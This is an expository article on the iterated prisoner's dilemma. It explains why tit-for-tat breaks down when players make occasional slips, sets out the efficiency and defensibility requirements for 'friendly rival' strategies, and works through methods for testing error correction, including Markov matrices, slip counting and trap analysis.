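# Error-correcting tit-for-tat strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

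## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what one mistake does to tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (c) or defect (d) without knowing the other's choice. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners questioned separately that gave the game its name. Biologists, economists and political scientists use it as a simple model of any relationship in which each side can gain at the other's expense.

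### The game and its repetition

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. The usual values are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
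| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs must meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. Against a cooperator, defecting scores 5 rather than 3, and against a defector it scores 1 rather than 0. The second, 2R > T + S, matters only when the same two people play repeatedly. Without it, they could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, each player scores 5 over two rounds by taking turns and 6 by cooperating.

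Two self-interested players who meet once will both defect. Repetition changes this only if they do not know when the game will stop. If they know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot retaliate afterward. Then neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, restates his theorem on how much future rounds must matter for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose a player values each round at a fraction w of the one before, for instance because the game continues with probability w. Against an opponent who always copies the player's last move, no strategy beats steady cooperation if w is at least the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S). With the payoffs above, those are 1/2 and 2/3, so a two-in-three chance of another round is enough.

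Work on mistakes usually takes the limiting case of an infinitely long game and scores a player by the long-run average payoff, the limit of the mean payoff over the first n rounds as n goes to infinity. Each player scores 3 if both always cooperate and 1 if both always defect.

### Strategies, memory and two kinds of mistake

A strategy is a rule that chooses a player's next move from the moves in the last m rounds, where m is the strategy's memory length. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) call both players' moves over those m rounds a state. They write each state with the player's own moves first and the co-player's second, both from oldest to most recent. For example, (cd, cc) means that both players cooperated two rounds ago, and that in the last round the player defected while the co-player cooperated. Each round has four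 possible outcomes, so there are 4 states for m=1, 16 for m=2 and 64 for m=3. A deterministic strategy picks c or d for every state, which gives 16 possible strategies for m=1, 65,536 for m=2 and about 2×10<sup>19</sup> for m=3.

Four of the one-round strategies come up constantly:

- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move.
- AllC always cooperates.
- AllD always defects.
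- Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, and from then on defects.

Written out as rules, with the player's own last move first in each column heading, they look like this.

| | after (c, c) | after (c, d) | after (d, c) | after (d, d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFT | c | d | c | d |
| AllC | c | c | c | c |
| AllD | d | d | d | d |
| Grim trigger | c | d | d | d |

Players can go wrong in two ways. In a slip, a player makes the opposite of the move the strategy calls for, and both players see the move actually made. Slips happen with a small probability e in each round, independently for the two players. Papers in the field call them implementation errors or, as in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), "trembling-hand" errors. In a misreading, a player makes the intended move but the co-player records it wrongly. The difference matters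 for repair because after a slip the players disagree only about why the move was made, whereas after a misreading they remember different histories. Slips are the simpler case, and "mistake" means a slip unless misreadings are mentioned by name.

### What Axelrod's tournaments showed

TFT became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The first had 14 entries, mainly from experts in game theory (Axelrod 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first with a mean of 504 points a match, ahead of the runner-up's 500. Full cooperation by both sides would have earned each 600. TFT also won the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could all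 study the results of the first before designing their programs (Axelrod 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

TFT won the first tournament without outscoring its co-player in any match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so by the end of a match the co-player has exploited TFT either as often as TFT has exploited the co-player or once more, and TFT can lose by at most T − S = 5 points. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the tournament's score table, in which TFT lost matches by 280 to 285 and by 225 to 230, each time because of one unanswered defection. TFT came first because it cooperated fully with the seven other entries that were never the first to defect, and kept its losses to the rest small.

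How much the two victories prove is open to doubt. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores of the first tournament and split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, TFT won 11 per cent of the finals and the best program won 30 per cent. The second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the entries to run again and played the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. TFT won 63 per cent of the runs. Nearly all the others went to Otto Borufsen's entry, third in the original, with 31 per cent. Borufsen had written a modified TFT with extra instructions for getting out of mutual defection and out of alternating defections, so at least one entrant had already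 seen where TFT was weak. The weakness hardly showed in the tournaments themselves, because the programs' moves always went through as intended. (Knight and colleagues also ran versions with noise, in which several obscure entries did well.)

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Two TFT players, A and B, are in a game where players sometimes make mistakes. Both cooperate until A defects by accident in round 3.

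| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | c | c | **d** | c | d | c | d | c |
| B's move | c | c | c | d | c | d | c | d |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and they keep swapping in every later round. This is the retaliation cycle, and it never ends, even though both players want to cooperate and both follow the rule perfectly from round 4 on. Each averages 2.5 per round.

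Only another slip can break the cycle, and it is as likely to make things worse as better. Suppose A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A slips, both cooperate and continue to do so. If B slips, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defections for 1 point each per round. A slip during mutual defection returns them to the retaliation cycle. Each of the three patterns (cooperation, the cycle and mutual defection) lasts until either player slips again, which takes about 1/(2e) rounds on average at a small slip rate e, or about 50 rounds at e = 0.01.

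How much time do they spend in each? The neatest way to see it is to follow a single move as it passes back and forth. A's move in round 1 becomes B's move in round 2, then A's in round 3, and so on, copied every time. B's move in round 1 starts a second chain of copies in the same way, and the two chains never touch. Along each chain the move stays as it was with probability 1−e and flips with probability e, and flips from c to d are exactly as likely as flips from d to c. In the long run, then, each chain is c half the time and d half the time. Because slips on one chain say nothing about slips on the other, the four joint outcomes (c, c), (c, d), (d, c) and (d, d) each take up a quarter of all rounds. The average payoff is

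(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 9/4 = 2.25.

The slip rate does not appear in the formula because lowering it lengthens the good spells and the bad spells in the same proportion. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the same formula, and in its table of payoffs under error, the entry for TFT against itself is the only one among AllC, AllD and TFT with no correction term in e. Two TFT players who never slip earn 3, while two who slip once in a million rounds earn 2.25. The payoff therefore drops abruptly when the slip rate rises above zero, instead of falling gradually as slips become more common.

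Here "in the long run" means over a number of rounds that is large compared with 1/e. If q is the chance that a given chain is at d in some round, the expected payoff in that round is 3 − q − q². Starting from cooperation with e = 0.01, q reaches about 0.32 by round 50, which lowers the expected payoff to 2.58. By round 200 the payoff is 2.27. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, the payoff would fall very little over 200 rounds. The 2.25 figure applies to long relationships, where it is hard to avoid because it doesn't depend on the opening moves either.

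Grim trigger does worse than TFT. After the first slip both players defect, and because a single slip cannot restore cooperation, they defect in nearly every round and earn close to 1 per round. Misreading a move causes the same problem under either strategy. If A plays TFT and wrongly records a defection by B, A retaliates and the cycle starts, but B cannot tell why A retaliated.

### The drift to unconditional cooperation

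TFT has a second weakness when strategies spread through a population. Suppose the members meet in pairs for long games, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common because people imitate them or because their users leave more offspring. If everyone else plays TFT, AllD cannot spread because it earns only about 1 per round, less than the TFT players earn with each other. AllC, however, can spread among TFT players.

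Without slips, TFT and AllC are indistinguishable, because everyone cooperates and earns 3 in every round. In a finite population, the number of AllC players therefore rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. This does no harm until an AllD player appears. If a fraction x of the residents play AllC, AllD earns 5 from each of them and 1 from each TFT player, for an average of 1 + 4x. This exceeds the residents' 3 when x is above one half, and AllD then spreads. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a population of 20 with no slips and slightly different payoffs (T=4). The population spent much of its time made up only of TFT and AllC players, and defectors could invade whenever AllC became common enough.

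When players slip, AllC can spread without luck. The formulas of Imhof and colleagues, which keep only the terms proportional to e, give these average payoffs for e = 0.01. Each number is the payoff to the strategy at the left of its row.

| | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | 2.99 | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| AllD | 4.94 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| TFT | 3.01 | 1.02 | 2.25 |

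A lone AllC player among TFT players earns 2.96, while the TFT players around it earn 2.25, because AllC never retaliates. After a mistake by either side, the TFT player defects at most once in response, and then both cooperate again. TFT earns slightly more than AllC when TFT is rare (3.01 against 2.99), so by these numbers AllC would spread to about 97 per cent of the population and stop. At that point, an AllD newcomer would earn about 4.8.

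Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, describe how a population cycles from TFT to AllC to AllD and back to TFT. A single AllC player is enough to gain a foothold among TFT players, and a single AllD player is enough among AllC players. Returning from AllD to TFT takes two TFT players, who can cooperate with each other, because one alone does no better than the defectors. The population therefore lingers in defection. Imhof and colleagues considered large populations in which new strategies appear very rarely. With only AllD and TFT available, the population ends up at TFT practically all the time. When AllC is also available, the population ends up at AllD.

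### Accident or attack

Both weaknesses come from the way TFT answers a defection, and it is hard to make TFT retaliate less readily because a player can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. After A's slip in round 3, B sees the state (cc, cd), meaning that B cooperated twice while A cooperated and then defected. B would see the same state if A had defected on purpose to find out what B would tolerate, but the two cases call for opposite replies. Retaliating against an accident starts the feud, but if B lets every isolated defection pass, an opponent can defect in every second round and collect (5 + 3)/2 = 4 on average, leaving B with 1.5.

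A is better placed to correct the mistake, because A knows which move the strategy called for and which move A actually made. But A can communicate only by making further moves, and an exploiter can make those moves too, so A needs a way to end the feud that an exploiter could not profit from imitating.

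## What the strategy must do: efficiency, defensibility and distinguishability

Yi and colleagues first wrote down what a good strategy would have to achieve and then searched for strategies that achieve it. They settled on three requirements, all concerning long-run average payoffs. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, later applied the same requirements to strategies with a longer memory. Below, π<sub>A</sub> is the average payoff of player A, who uses the strategy, and π<sub>B</sub> is that of the co-player B.

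### The three requirements

Efficiency concerns two players who both use the strategy. Their payoffs must approach R as slips become rare:

lim<sub>e→0</sub> π<sub>A</sub> = lim<sub>e→0</sub> π<sub>B</sub> = R.

A strategy is efficient if two players who both use it average 3 points each per round as slips become rare. Mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so they can reach that average only by cooperating in practically every round. To test for efficiency, the game must first run forever at a fixed slip rate e, and only then is e lowered toward zero. TFT fails because its payoff against itself stays at 2.25 however small e becomes, while AllC passes. The argument for requiring efficiency is that a good strategy attracts users, who then play each other.

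Defensibility concerns every possible co-player:

lim<sub>e→0</sub> (π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>) ≥ 0, whatever strategy B uses.

The two players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, when the defector earns T − S = 5 more. Over any stretch of play, A's total minus B's total is therefore 5 × (A's defections − B's defections). A's strategy is defensible if, in the long run, A defects at least as often as B, even if B has a longer memory, plays at random, or knows A's strategy in full. TFT is defensible because it repeats each of B's defections one round later. In practice, Yi and colleagues require that A earn at least as much as B over every loop the strategy permits, where a loop is a sequence of states that ends where it began.

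Distinguishability concerns a co-player who plays AllC. Here A must earn strictly more, and the gap must survive as slips become rare:

lim<sub>e→0</sub> (π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>) > 0 when B plays AllC.

When TFT plays AllC at e = 0.01, TFT earns 3.01 per round and AllC earns 2.96. The gap is 5e, so it shrinks to zero as e does. For a gap to persist, the effect of one slip must last until the next. For instance, A defects by accident, sees that B does not retaliate, and keeps defecting. Runs of defection and runs of cooperation then both last on the order of 1/e rounds, so each keeps its share of the rounds as e falls.

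The strategy must exploit AllC, even though AllC is harmless, to prevent the drift from TFT to AllC that lets defectors into a population. Suppose one AllC player joins a population whose strategy is both efficient and distinguishable. When it plays a user of that strategy, the two average at most 3, and the AllC player gets less than its opponent, so it earns less than 3. The users earn 3 with each other, so AllC cannot spread by drift.

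This prevents only direct invasion. Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, point out that AllC or another strategy may still invade through a third strategy. In the simulations in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021), this intermediate strategy cooperated after every outcome except mutual defection. Users of the paper's error-correcting strategy earned no more than users of the intermediate strategy, so the intermediate strategy could spread by chance. It could then be replaced by win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1.

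### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, classified strategies by their effect on the co-player's payoff. A partner strategy lets both players share the best joint outcome equally, and a co-player who tries to get more ends up with less. A player using a competitive strategy never gets less than the co-player. Later papers call competitive strategies "rival", which means the same as "defensible".

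Both classes limit B's payoff, but a partner strategy caps it at R regardless of what A earns, whereas defensibility compares it with A's payoff. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) shows the difference on a graph with A's average payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. Any pair of average payoffs lies within the four-sided figure whose corners are the four outcomes of a single round, and A's strategy can rule out part of that figure.

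| A's strategy | Limit on B | Corners of the region that remains (A's payoff, B's payoff) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | None | (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3), (5, 0) |
| Partner | B gets at most 3 | (1, 1), (0.5, 3), (3, 3), (5, 0) |
| Rival | B gets at most what A gets | (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 0) |
| Friendly rival | As for a rival, and two users get 3 each | (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 0) |

Win-stay, lose-shift reaches the corner at (0.5, 3) when it plays AllD. It alternates between cooperating and defecting because neither move earns it as much as 3, so it collects 0 and 1 in turn while the defector collects 5 and 1. The defector averages 3 per round, and win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5. This satisfies the cap, which guarantees only that the defector gets no more than it would by cooperating.

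The rival's triangle lies inside the partner's region, because its highest point is (3, 3). A strategy that is both efficient and defensible is therefore also a partner, and Murase and Baek call it a friendly rival. TFT and grim trigger are friendly rivals if players never make mistakes, but when players do, no strategy with a memory of one round qualifies. Of the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds, Murase and Baek count 7,639 that are efficient, 2,144 that are defensible and 8 that are both.

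### Why neither player gains by switching

When both players use a friendly rival strategy, neither can do better by switching to any other strategy while the other player keeps theirs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

1. Before the switch, both earn R, by efficiency.
2. After it, every round gives the two players 2R, T + S or 2P between them. None of these exceeds 2R, so (π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>)/2 ≤ R.
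3. By defensibility π<sub>A</sub> ≥ π<sub>B</sub>, so the average of the two is at least B's own payoff: (π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>)/2 ≥ π<sub>B</sub>.
4. Together, π<sub>B</sub> ≤ R. The switch has gained B nothing.

Step 2 of the argument requires 2R ≥ T + S. If T were 7, for example, B could alternate between defecting and cooperating against a TFT player. Each would then exploit the other every second round and average 3.5, more than they would get from steady cooperation. TFT would still be defensible, since neither player gets ahead.

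Step 2 also needs R ≥ P, and counting defections needs T > S. Murase and Baek state that their results require nothing else of the payoffs. The results also hold in the snowdrift game (T > R > S > P), where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and in the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), where the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. A player can therefore use a friendly rival without knowing either player's exact payoffs. This is not true of partner strategies in general. For example, if T were 5.5 instead of 5, AllD would average 3.25 against win-stay, lose-shift, which would then no longer be a partner.

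The equilibrium allows other replies that also earn 3, so a go-between strategy can drift in. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) defines partner strategies as those that sustain full cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, so every friendly rival is a partner by that definition too.

Because defensibility covers co-players who know the strategy, its user loses nothing by announcing it. By contrast, announcing a rule that leaves isolated defections unpunished would invite them. Murase and Baek argue that announcing a friendly rival strategy is useful, because a co-player who knows it from the start can see that adopting it too is a best reply. It also helps that the rule is deterministic, because the co-player can check each move against it, which is hard when a strategy forgives at random.

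### Fifty rounds instead of infinitely many

The definitions assume that slips are rare, that the game lasts much longer than 1/e rounds, and that a point counts the same no matter when a player earns it. Yi and colleagues warn that any departure from these "highly ideal conditions" may limit the use of their strategy.

In a game of 50 rounds with e = 0.01, the two players make one slip between them on average, and in 37 per cent of games (0.99<sup>100</sup>) they make none. Long-run averages are a poor guide to such short games, and the opening moves, which the definitions leave out, matter a great deal. Two players who start in mutual defection and need a slip to escape it will defect for the whole game 37 per cent of the time. A cooperative opening is therefore essential. Efficiency still raises scores after such an opening, though by less than in a long game. Two TFT players average about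 2.77 over the 50 rounds. Players who repair every slip in two rounds, with one defection each, score 5 points instead of 6 over those rounds and average about 2.98 over the game.

Defensibility limits how far A can fall behind B. Without slips, TFT can fall at most 5 points behind, as in Axelrod's tournament, and Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that no opponent can exceed this limit. The limit equals the largest payoff difference in one round, and it holds in every symmetric two-player, two-move game. Other defensible strategies with finite memory have a similar limit. Between A's slips, play consists of loops, which give B no advantage, and a remainder that passes through no state twice, so B's lead cannot keep growing.

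Against AllD, a TFT player falls 5 points behind in round 1 and another 5 with every accidental cooperation, for an average total of 7.4 over 50 rounds. The error-correcting strategies found by Yi and colleagues and by Murase and Baek do slightly worse. After an accidental cooperation during mutual defection, a player using one of them cooperates once more, in case the other player is ready to cooperate. A defector exploits both moves and finishes nearly 10 points ahead. But the defector scores only about 58 points in total, compared with about 149 if it had adopted the same strategy as its opponent.

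The equilibrium argument weakens in the same way. If B's lead can never exceed 5 points, steps 2 to 4 show that B gains at most 2.5 points over the whole game by deviating. For example, if both players know that round 50 is the last, B can defect in it and collect 2 extra points.

### Players who discount the future

If later rounds count for less, a strategy that cooperates from the first round can be nearly defensible but not exactly so. An AllD player gets ahead in round 1 against anyone who opens with cooperation, and it never scores less than its opponent in a later round because it always defects. When each round counts for a fraction w of the one before, a TFT player falls behind its opponent by at most 5(1 − w) per round on average. This is 0.1 at w = 0.98, which corresponds to an expected game of 50 rounds.

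Discounting also brings in a stricter test of equilibrium, called subgame perfection. A strategy is subgame perfect if following it is a best reply to a co-player who also uses it, after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) states the condition for discounted games with slips, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes subgame perfection as a test of whether threats are credible, meaning that players would really carry out the punishments they threaten.

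TFT players would not, and *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) uses a pair of them as its example of a Nash equilibrium that fails the test. Suppose B has just defected once, and both will play TFT from now on. If A retaliates, A's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5, for a discounted average of 5/(1 + w). If A lets the defection pass, both cooperate and A gets 3 every round. Letting it pass is better for every w above 2/3. At w = 0.9, for example, A averages 3 instead of 2.63.

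The strategy that Yi and colleagues found also fails, but in mutual defection. Two users in that state should both keep defecting, yet if either one cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. A player could cooperate on purpose, losing 1 point now and gaining 2 extra in every later round, which is worthwhile whenever w exceeds 1/3. This failure is fairly benign, because the deviation only ends the defection sooner. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of the all-or-none strategies, which come from different requirements. Murase and Baek note that these are subgame perfect when cooperation is profitable enough, but not defensible.

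### Staying level and earning well

A strategy can avoid ever falling behind its co-player and still earn little. AllD does this, and two AllD players earn only about 1 each. Against a TFT co-player at e = 0.01, an AllC player ends up 0.05 behind but earns 0.71 more than a second TFT player, who would stay level. Extortionate strategies, which secure their user the larger share of any gain above mutual defection, have the same problem on a larger scale. Murase and Baek note that selection favours them only in very small populations, because they exploit each other so heavily.

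Efficiency requires two players using the same strategy to earn a payoff of 3 each, which rules out AllD and the extortioners. No strategy can guarantee a high payoff against an unknown co-player, since an AllD co-player holds everyone to 1 or less. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the types of tournament they tried.

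In the rival's triangle, B's payoff reaches 3 only at (3, 3), so a co-player who seeks the highest available payoff also gives A 3. Against win-stay, lose-shift, B can get the same 3 by always defecting, which leaves A with 0.5. The triangle's incentive to cooperate works only on co-players who look for their best reply. Many simple strategies don't, and a strict player can then spend much of the game in mutual defection. When Murase and Baek matched the three- and four-player versions of their strategy with randomly drawn co-players, its user behaved much like an AllD player in most games.

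## Testing whether cooperation returns after a mistake

Checking efficiency requires studying only how a strategy plays against a copy of itself. One way to do this is the matrix method, which calculates how often each outcome occurs at a given slip rate e, then repeats the calculation as e shrinks. It also gives payoffs at realistic slip rates. The other way is slip counting, which ignores probabilities and finds how many slips it takes to move the two players from one pattern of play to another. This shows why a strategy passes or fails.

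### The matrix method

In their 2023 work on grouping, Murase and Baek set out the calculation for two players who remember one round. It starts from the move each player intends after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Each player independently makes the intended move with probability 1−e and the opposite move with probability e, so the probability of each outcome in the next round is the product of the two players' probabilities.

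Win-stay, lose-shift is an easy first example because two players using it always intend the same move. They intend to cooperate if their last moves matched and to defect if they differed. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next round's outcomes.

| Last round | next (c, c) | next (c, d) | next (d, c) | next (d, d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (c, c) | (1−e)² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | e² |
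| (c, d) | e² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | (1−e)² |
| (d, c) | e² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | (1−e)² |
| (d, d) | (1−e)² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | e² |

As long as e is above zero, each of the four outcomes takes up a fixed share of the rounds in the long run, whatever the opening moves were. These shares are called the stationary distribution. We can calculate them because each outcome's share must equal the sum, over the four rows, of the row's share times its entry in that outcome's column.

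Here the two middle columns contain e(1−e) in every row, so (c, d) and (d, c) each take up e(1−e) of the rounds. Mutual defection nearly always follows one of these outcomes, so its share is 2e(1−e)³ plus a term of order e². At e = 0.01, both players cooperate in 96.1 per cent of rounds, mutual defection and one-sided defection account for about 2 per cent each, and each player's average payoff is 2.951. As e falls, the shares of mutual and one-sided defection shrink in proportion to it and the payoff approaches 3, so win-stay, lose-shift is efficient.

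Two grim trigger players intend to cooperate only after (c, c). Let x be the share of mutual cooperation. It follows itself unless someone slips, and it follows any other outcome only if both players slip in the same round, so

x = (1−e)²x + e²(1−x).

The share of rounds in which both players cooperate is exactly x = e/2. At e = 0.01 that is one round in 200, and the share falls further as slips become rarer.

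| Payoff against itself | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | Limit as e → 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.951 | 2.995 | 3 |
| TFT | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1.040 | 1.004 | 1 |

The same method works for longer memories with a bigger table, 16 by 16 for two rounds and 64 by 64 for three. Most entries are zero because each state has only four possible next states, which differ only in the latest moves. Yi and colleagues tested all 65,536 two-round strategies to see which states took up most of the rounds as e approached zero. A single small value of e is usually enough. Murase and Baek count a strategy as efficient if its users cooperate in more than 99 per cent of rounds at e = 10<sup>−4</sup>, and report that the exact threshold hardly matters. Win-stay, lose-shift reaches 99.97 per cent and TFT 50 per cent.

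If e is set to zero from the start, two grim trigger players cooperate forever or defect forever depending on their opening moves, and the table cannot show which outcome would survive an occasional mistake. Rare slips can also change the results in whole populations. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, studied deterministic strategies that react only to the co-player's last move. Repeated play helped cooperation evolve when nobody made errors, but this advantage disappeared entirely at any positive error rate.

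Very small values of e cause a different problem. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, warn that the calculation can become numerically unstable and seem to converge to the wrong limit. For example, if a change of pattern takes three slips, its probability is of order 10<sup>−12</sup> at e = 10<sup>−4</sup>, and rounding errors can exceed it. Their algorithm finds the limit exactly. It sets e to zero, merges each group of states that play cannot leave without a slip, speeds up time so that the rare moves between merged states become ordinary ones, and repeats until only one state remains.

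### Counting slips

Murase and Baek devised their 2020 procedure to judge efficiency more quickly. It represents play as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow from each state to the next.

1. Draw the graph for two copies of the strategy that never slip. Each state leads to exactly one other, so play from any starting point must end in a loop. If it always ends in mutual cooperation, the strategy is efficient.
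2. If there are other loops, try every possible single slip from each loop and follow the arrows to see where play ends up. The strategy fails if one slip can take the players from mutual cooperation to a different loop. It passes if cooperation survives every single slip and one slip is enough to reach cooperation from every other loop.
3. If neither is true, try two slips, then three, and so on. Loops that have already drained into cooperation count as part of it from then on.

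The procedure always ends, because with enough slips players can get from any state to any other.

If it takes j slips to leave cooperation and k slips to leave the other pattern, the players stay in each for a time of order 1/e<sup>j</sup> and 1/e<sup>k</sup> respectively. When j is larger than k, the other pattern's share of the rounds is of order e<sup>j−k</sup>, which goes to zero as e does. When j equals k, both patterns keep a fixed share. Murase and Baek illustrate this with a made-up chain of four states in which a slip in the bad pattern can lead to the good one, but a slip in the good pattern can't lead to the bad one. The chain spends 1/(1+e) of the time in the good pattern and the rest in the state where slips from that pattern are being corrected. If a slip of the same probability also leads from the good pattern to the bad one, each gets half the time as e goes to zero.

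Win-stay, lose-shift passes at step 1. Here A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | c | **d** | d | c |
| B's move | c | c | d | c |
| A's payoff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A's mistaken defection in round 2 earns 5, so A repeats it. B earns 0 and switches to defection. After one round of mutual defection, both switch back to cooperation. The pair scores 7 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 12. Together they make 2e slips per round, so the loss per round is 10e for the pair and 5e for each player, in line with the 2.951 from the matrix. A second slip during the repair only delays the return to cooperation, because every state leads back to it within two rounds.

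Grim trigger fails at step 2 because one slip ends cooperation, and restoring it takes two slips in the same round. At e = 0.01, cooperation therefore lasts about 50 rounds and mutual defection about 10,000, the same ratio as in the matrix. TFT also fails at step 2. One slip leads from cooperation to the retaliation cycle, and one slip can lead back, so no pattern dominates and the payoff stays at 2.25.

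When there are several patterns, comparing them two at a time can mislead, because the players may get from one to another by way of a third. The general rule is a theorem of the economist Peyton Young, which *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) restates for a problem about communication. For each pattern, the theorem considers every tree of routes by which the players could reach it from all the others, and counts the slips along the branches. Young calls the smallest such total the pattern's stochastic potential. As e goes to zero, only the pattern or patterns with the lowest potential keep a share of the rounds.

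### A strategy that passes although mutual defection survives a slip

Murase and Baek use the label ES1 for one of the three-round strategies they worked through in detail. If one of two ES1 players defects by accident, the other retaliates once while the first cooperates, and then both cooperate. The repair takes two rounds, and the pair loses 2 points.

Mutual defection is also stable against a single slip. If one player cooperates by accident, the other keeps defecting and the first goes back to defecting. Testing only single slips therefore cannot show whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection prevails. Two ES1 players can settle into three patterns other than cooperation. Murase and Baek give the slip counts for mutual defection, and the other counts follow from tracing each slip through their table of ES1's 64 moves.

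| Pattern | Slips to get there from cooperation | Slips to get back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation cycle | 2 | 1 |
| Both cooperate, then both defect, in step | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual defection | 3 | 2 |

One way into mutual defection is for the same player to defect by accident three rounds running. By then the other player has retaliated twice, and neither finds a way back. One way out is for the same player to cooperate by accident twice running:

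| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's move | d | **c** | **c** | d | c | c |
| B's move | d | d | d | c | c | c |

After the second slip, B cooperates while A defects once more, and from round 5 both cooperate. So ES1 remains undecided after one slip and passes after two. Young's rule gives the same result, since a tree leading to cooperation needs at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 slips, while a tree leading to any of the other three patterns needs at least 5.

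### Traps at realistic slip rates

Both methods give the outcome as the slip rate approaches zero, but they don't show how low the rate must be for that limit to be a good approximation. For some efficient strategies, it must be much lower than one in a hundred.

The usual shortcut for estimating the payoff at a given e is to count the points lost while the players repair one slip, as in the calculation for win-stay, lose-shift above. This ignores the chance that a second slip interrupts the repair, which matters if the second slip puts the players in a trap that only a further slip can end. Two slips close together have a probability of order e², which seems negligible for most strategies, but the trap lasts for a time of order 1/e, so its share of all rounds is of order e² × 1/e = e. Ordinary repairs also take up a share of order e, so neither loss becomes negligible next to the other as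 e falls.

CAPRI, another three-round strategy from Murase and Baek's 2020 search, shows how large the difference can be. Like ES1, it repairs a slip in two rounds, so the shortcut gives 3 − 2e, or 2.98 at e = 0.01. But if either player slips again in any of the three rounds after the first slip, both end up in mutual defection.

- The first slip has probability 2e per round, and a second one in the next three rounds has probability of about 6e, which together give 12e².
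- Two slips in the same round lead to mutual defection as well, which adds e².
- In mutual defection, one accidental cooperation by either player is enough to restore cooperation, so the trap lasts about 1/(2e) rounds.

The trap's share of the rounds is therefore 13e²/(2e) = 6.5e, or about 6.5 per cent at e = 0.01. Each player loses 2 points per round in the trap, which lowers the average payoff by 13e. This loss is more than six times the loss from the repairs, and it brings the payoff down to about 2.85.

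Counting the same way for the other efficient strategies gives the figures below, which ignore terms of order e² and smaller. Yi and colleagues found TFT-ATFT, which takes three rounds to repair a mistake.

| Strategy | Loss from repairs | Loss from traps | Payoff at e = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5e | 0 | 2.95 |
| ES1 | 2e | 4.3e | 2.94 |
| TFT-ATFT | 6e | 3e | 2.91 |
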